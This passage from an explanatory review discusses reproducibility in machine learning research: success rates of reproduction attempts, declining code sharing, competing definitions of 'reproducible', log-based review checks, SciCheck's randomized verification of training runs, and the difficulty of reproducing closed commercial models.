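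Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers and succeeded with 63.5 percent. He succeeded 85 percent of the time when the authors helped and 4 percent when they didn't reply. Authors who trust their results may be more willing to help, so the gap doesn't prove that missing information caused the failures. But expert advice made almost no difference in Many Labs 5, so machine learning may have more of a reporting problem than psychology does.

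The gains in code sharing have partly reversed. In *Position* (September 2026), Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet examined the papers accepted by five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. The share with public code rose for several years, then fell markedly at all five in 2025, with the decline starting in 2023 at two of them. Papers with code averaged more than twice as many citations as those without, though better papers may be more likely to come with code.

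### What researchers mean by "reproducible"

The old confusion over terms persists in machine learning, where "reproducible" can mean several different achievements.

| What "reproducible" means | Where the meaning appears |
|---|---|
| Rerunning the authors' code gives the same score | Pineau and colleagues |
| New code written from the description gives statistically similar scores | Bouthillier and colleagues, as "results reproducibility" |
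| A different experiment supports the same conclusion | Drummond; Bouthillier and colleagues, as "inferential reproducibility" |
| The code and data are available and the analysis is correct | Kapoor and Narayanan |

Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, add a fifth meaning, that a user can run the method and understand what it produces. After confirming that every program worked, they gave 47 people a common computational social science method, such as sorting posts by topic, and watched them try to run it. People did better with improved instructions, and best when they also had a ready-made computing environment. The groups worked on different programs, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of this help, but the study shows that people can still fail to use working code.

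Even reproducibility in its narrowest sense is hard to achieve. Momeni and colleagues cite a large analysis of language-processing research in which only 14 percent of repeated scores exactly matched the original and 59 percent were worse. Like the shrinking effects in SCORE, this suggests that authors tend to publish their luckier results, although people who repeat an experiment may also tune it less well.

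### Training runs that outsiders can't repeat

Most researchers can't afford to retrain the largest models. Momeni and colleagues cite estimates in the millions of dollars for a single model. Hicsonmez and colleagues therefore propose checks that don't require retraining. Authors would submit the automatic logs of their training runs, and reviewers would check whether the logs match the paper. Authors would also submit the model's outputs and the code that scores them, so that a reviewer could recalculate the score. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about 5 minutes for a short script and up to an hour for a long one.

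These checks would catch copying and scoring errors. A dishonest author could still forge the files, and Hicsonmez and colleagues admit that logs don't fully rule out leakage.

Other researchers are trying to verify the training itself. An ordinary calculation is easy to check by repeating it, but two honestly conducted training runs with different starting values produce different models, so there is no single right answer to compare with. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) therefore repeat only short stretches of the training. The scientist posts a plan, trains the model and records regular snapshots in a log that nobody can secretly change. A verifier then picks a few stretches at random, restarts the training from the snapshot at the beginning of each and checks that it leads to the next snapshot. The verifier also trains another model and compares general statistics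 from the two runs.

If a share s of the stretches is fabricated and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k

A verifier who makes ten checks has about a 97 percent chance of catching a scientist who fabricated 30 percent of the run, but only about a 10 percent chance if the scientist fabricated 1 percent. The scientist must not know in advance which stretches the verifier will choose.

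In tests on three kinds of network, the verification system caught most cheating and rejected at most 4.4 percent of honest runs. The networks had 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, compared with many billions in large language models. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one training run, mostly because the verifier also trains a model. This would be too expensive for the largest models.

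SciCheck also covers less than most readers of a paper want to know. It checks that a run followed its posted plan, but not how the scientist arrived at the plan. A team could privately train a hundred versions, post the plan for the luckiest one and pass every check. Its claim that the method beats a rival would then be no better supported than if the team had picked the best of a hundred seeds.

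Closed commercial models are even harder to reproduce, because outsiders have neither the training data nor the code. Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that secrecy and science can be combined, because a paper has little scientific value unless it contains enough detail to rebuild the method, and if it does, secrecy gains the company only a little time. Companies often compromise by releasing the trained parameters without the training code. Outsiders can then test the model but can hardly find out what data it was trained on.

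Outsiders can't check a claim by the company that a new training technique made its model better at mathematics, because they can't train the model with and without the technique. They can check a claim that the model answers 80 percent of a certain kind of mathematics question, because anyone who can use the model can write new questions of that kind and count the right answers, as Recht and colleagues did with photographs. Such a claim is replicable even though the original result is not reproducible. The company has to say what kind of question it means and keep the same version of the model available long enough for somebody to test it.
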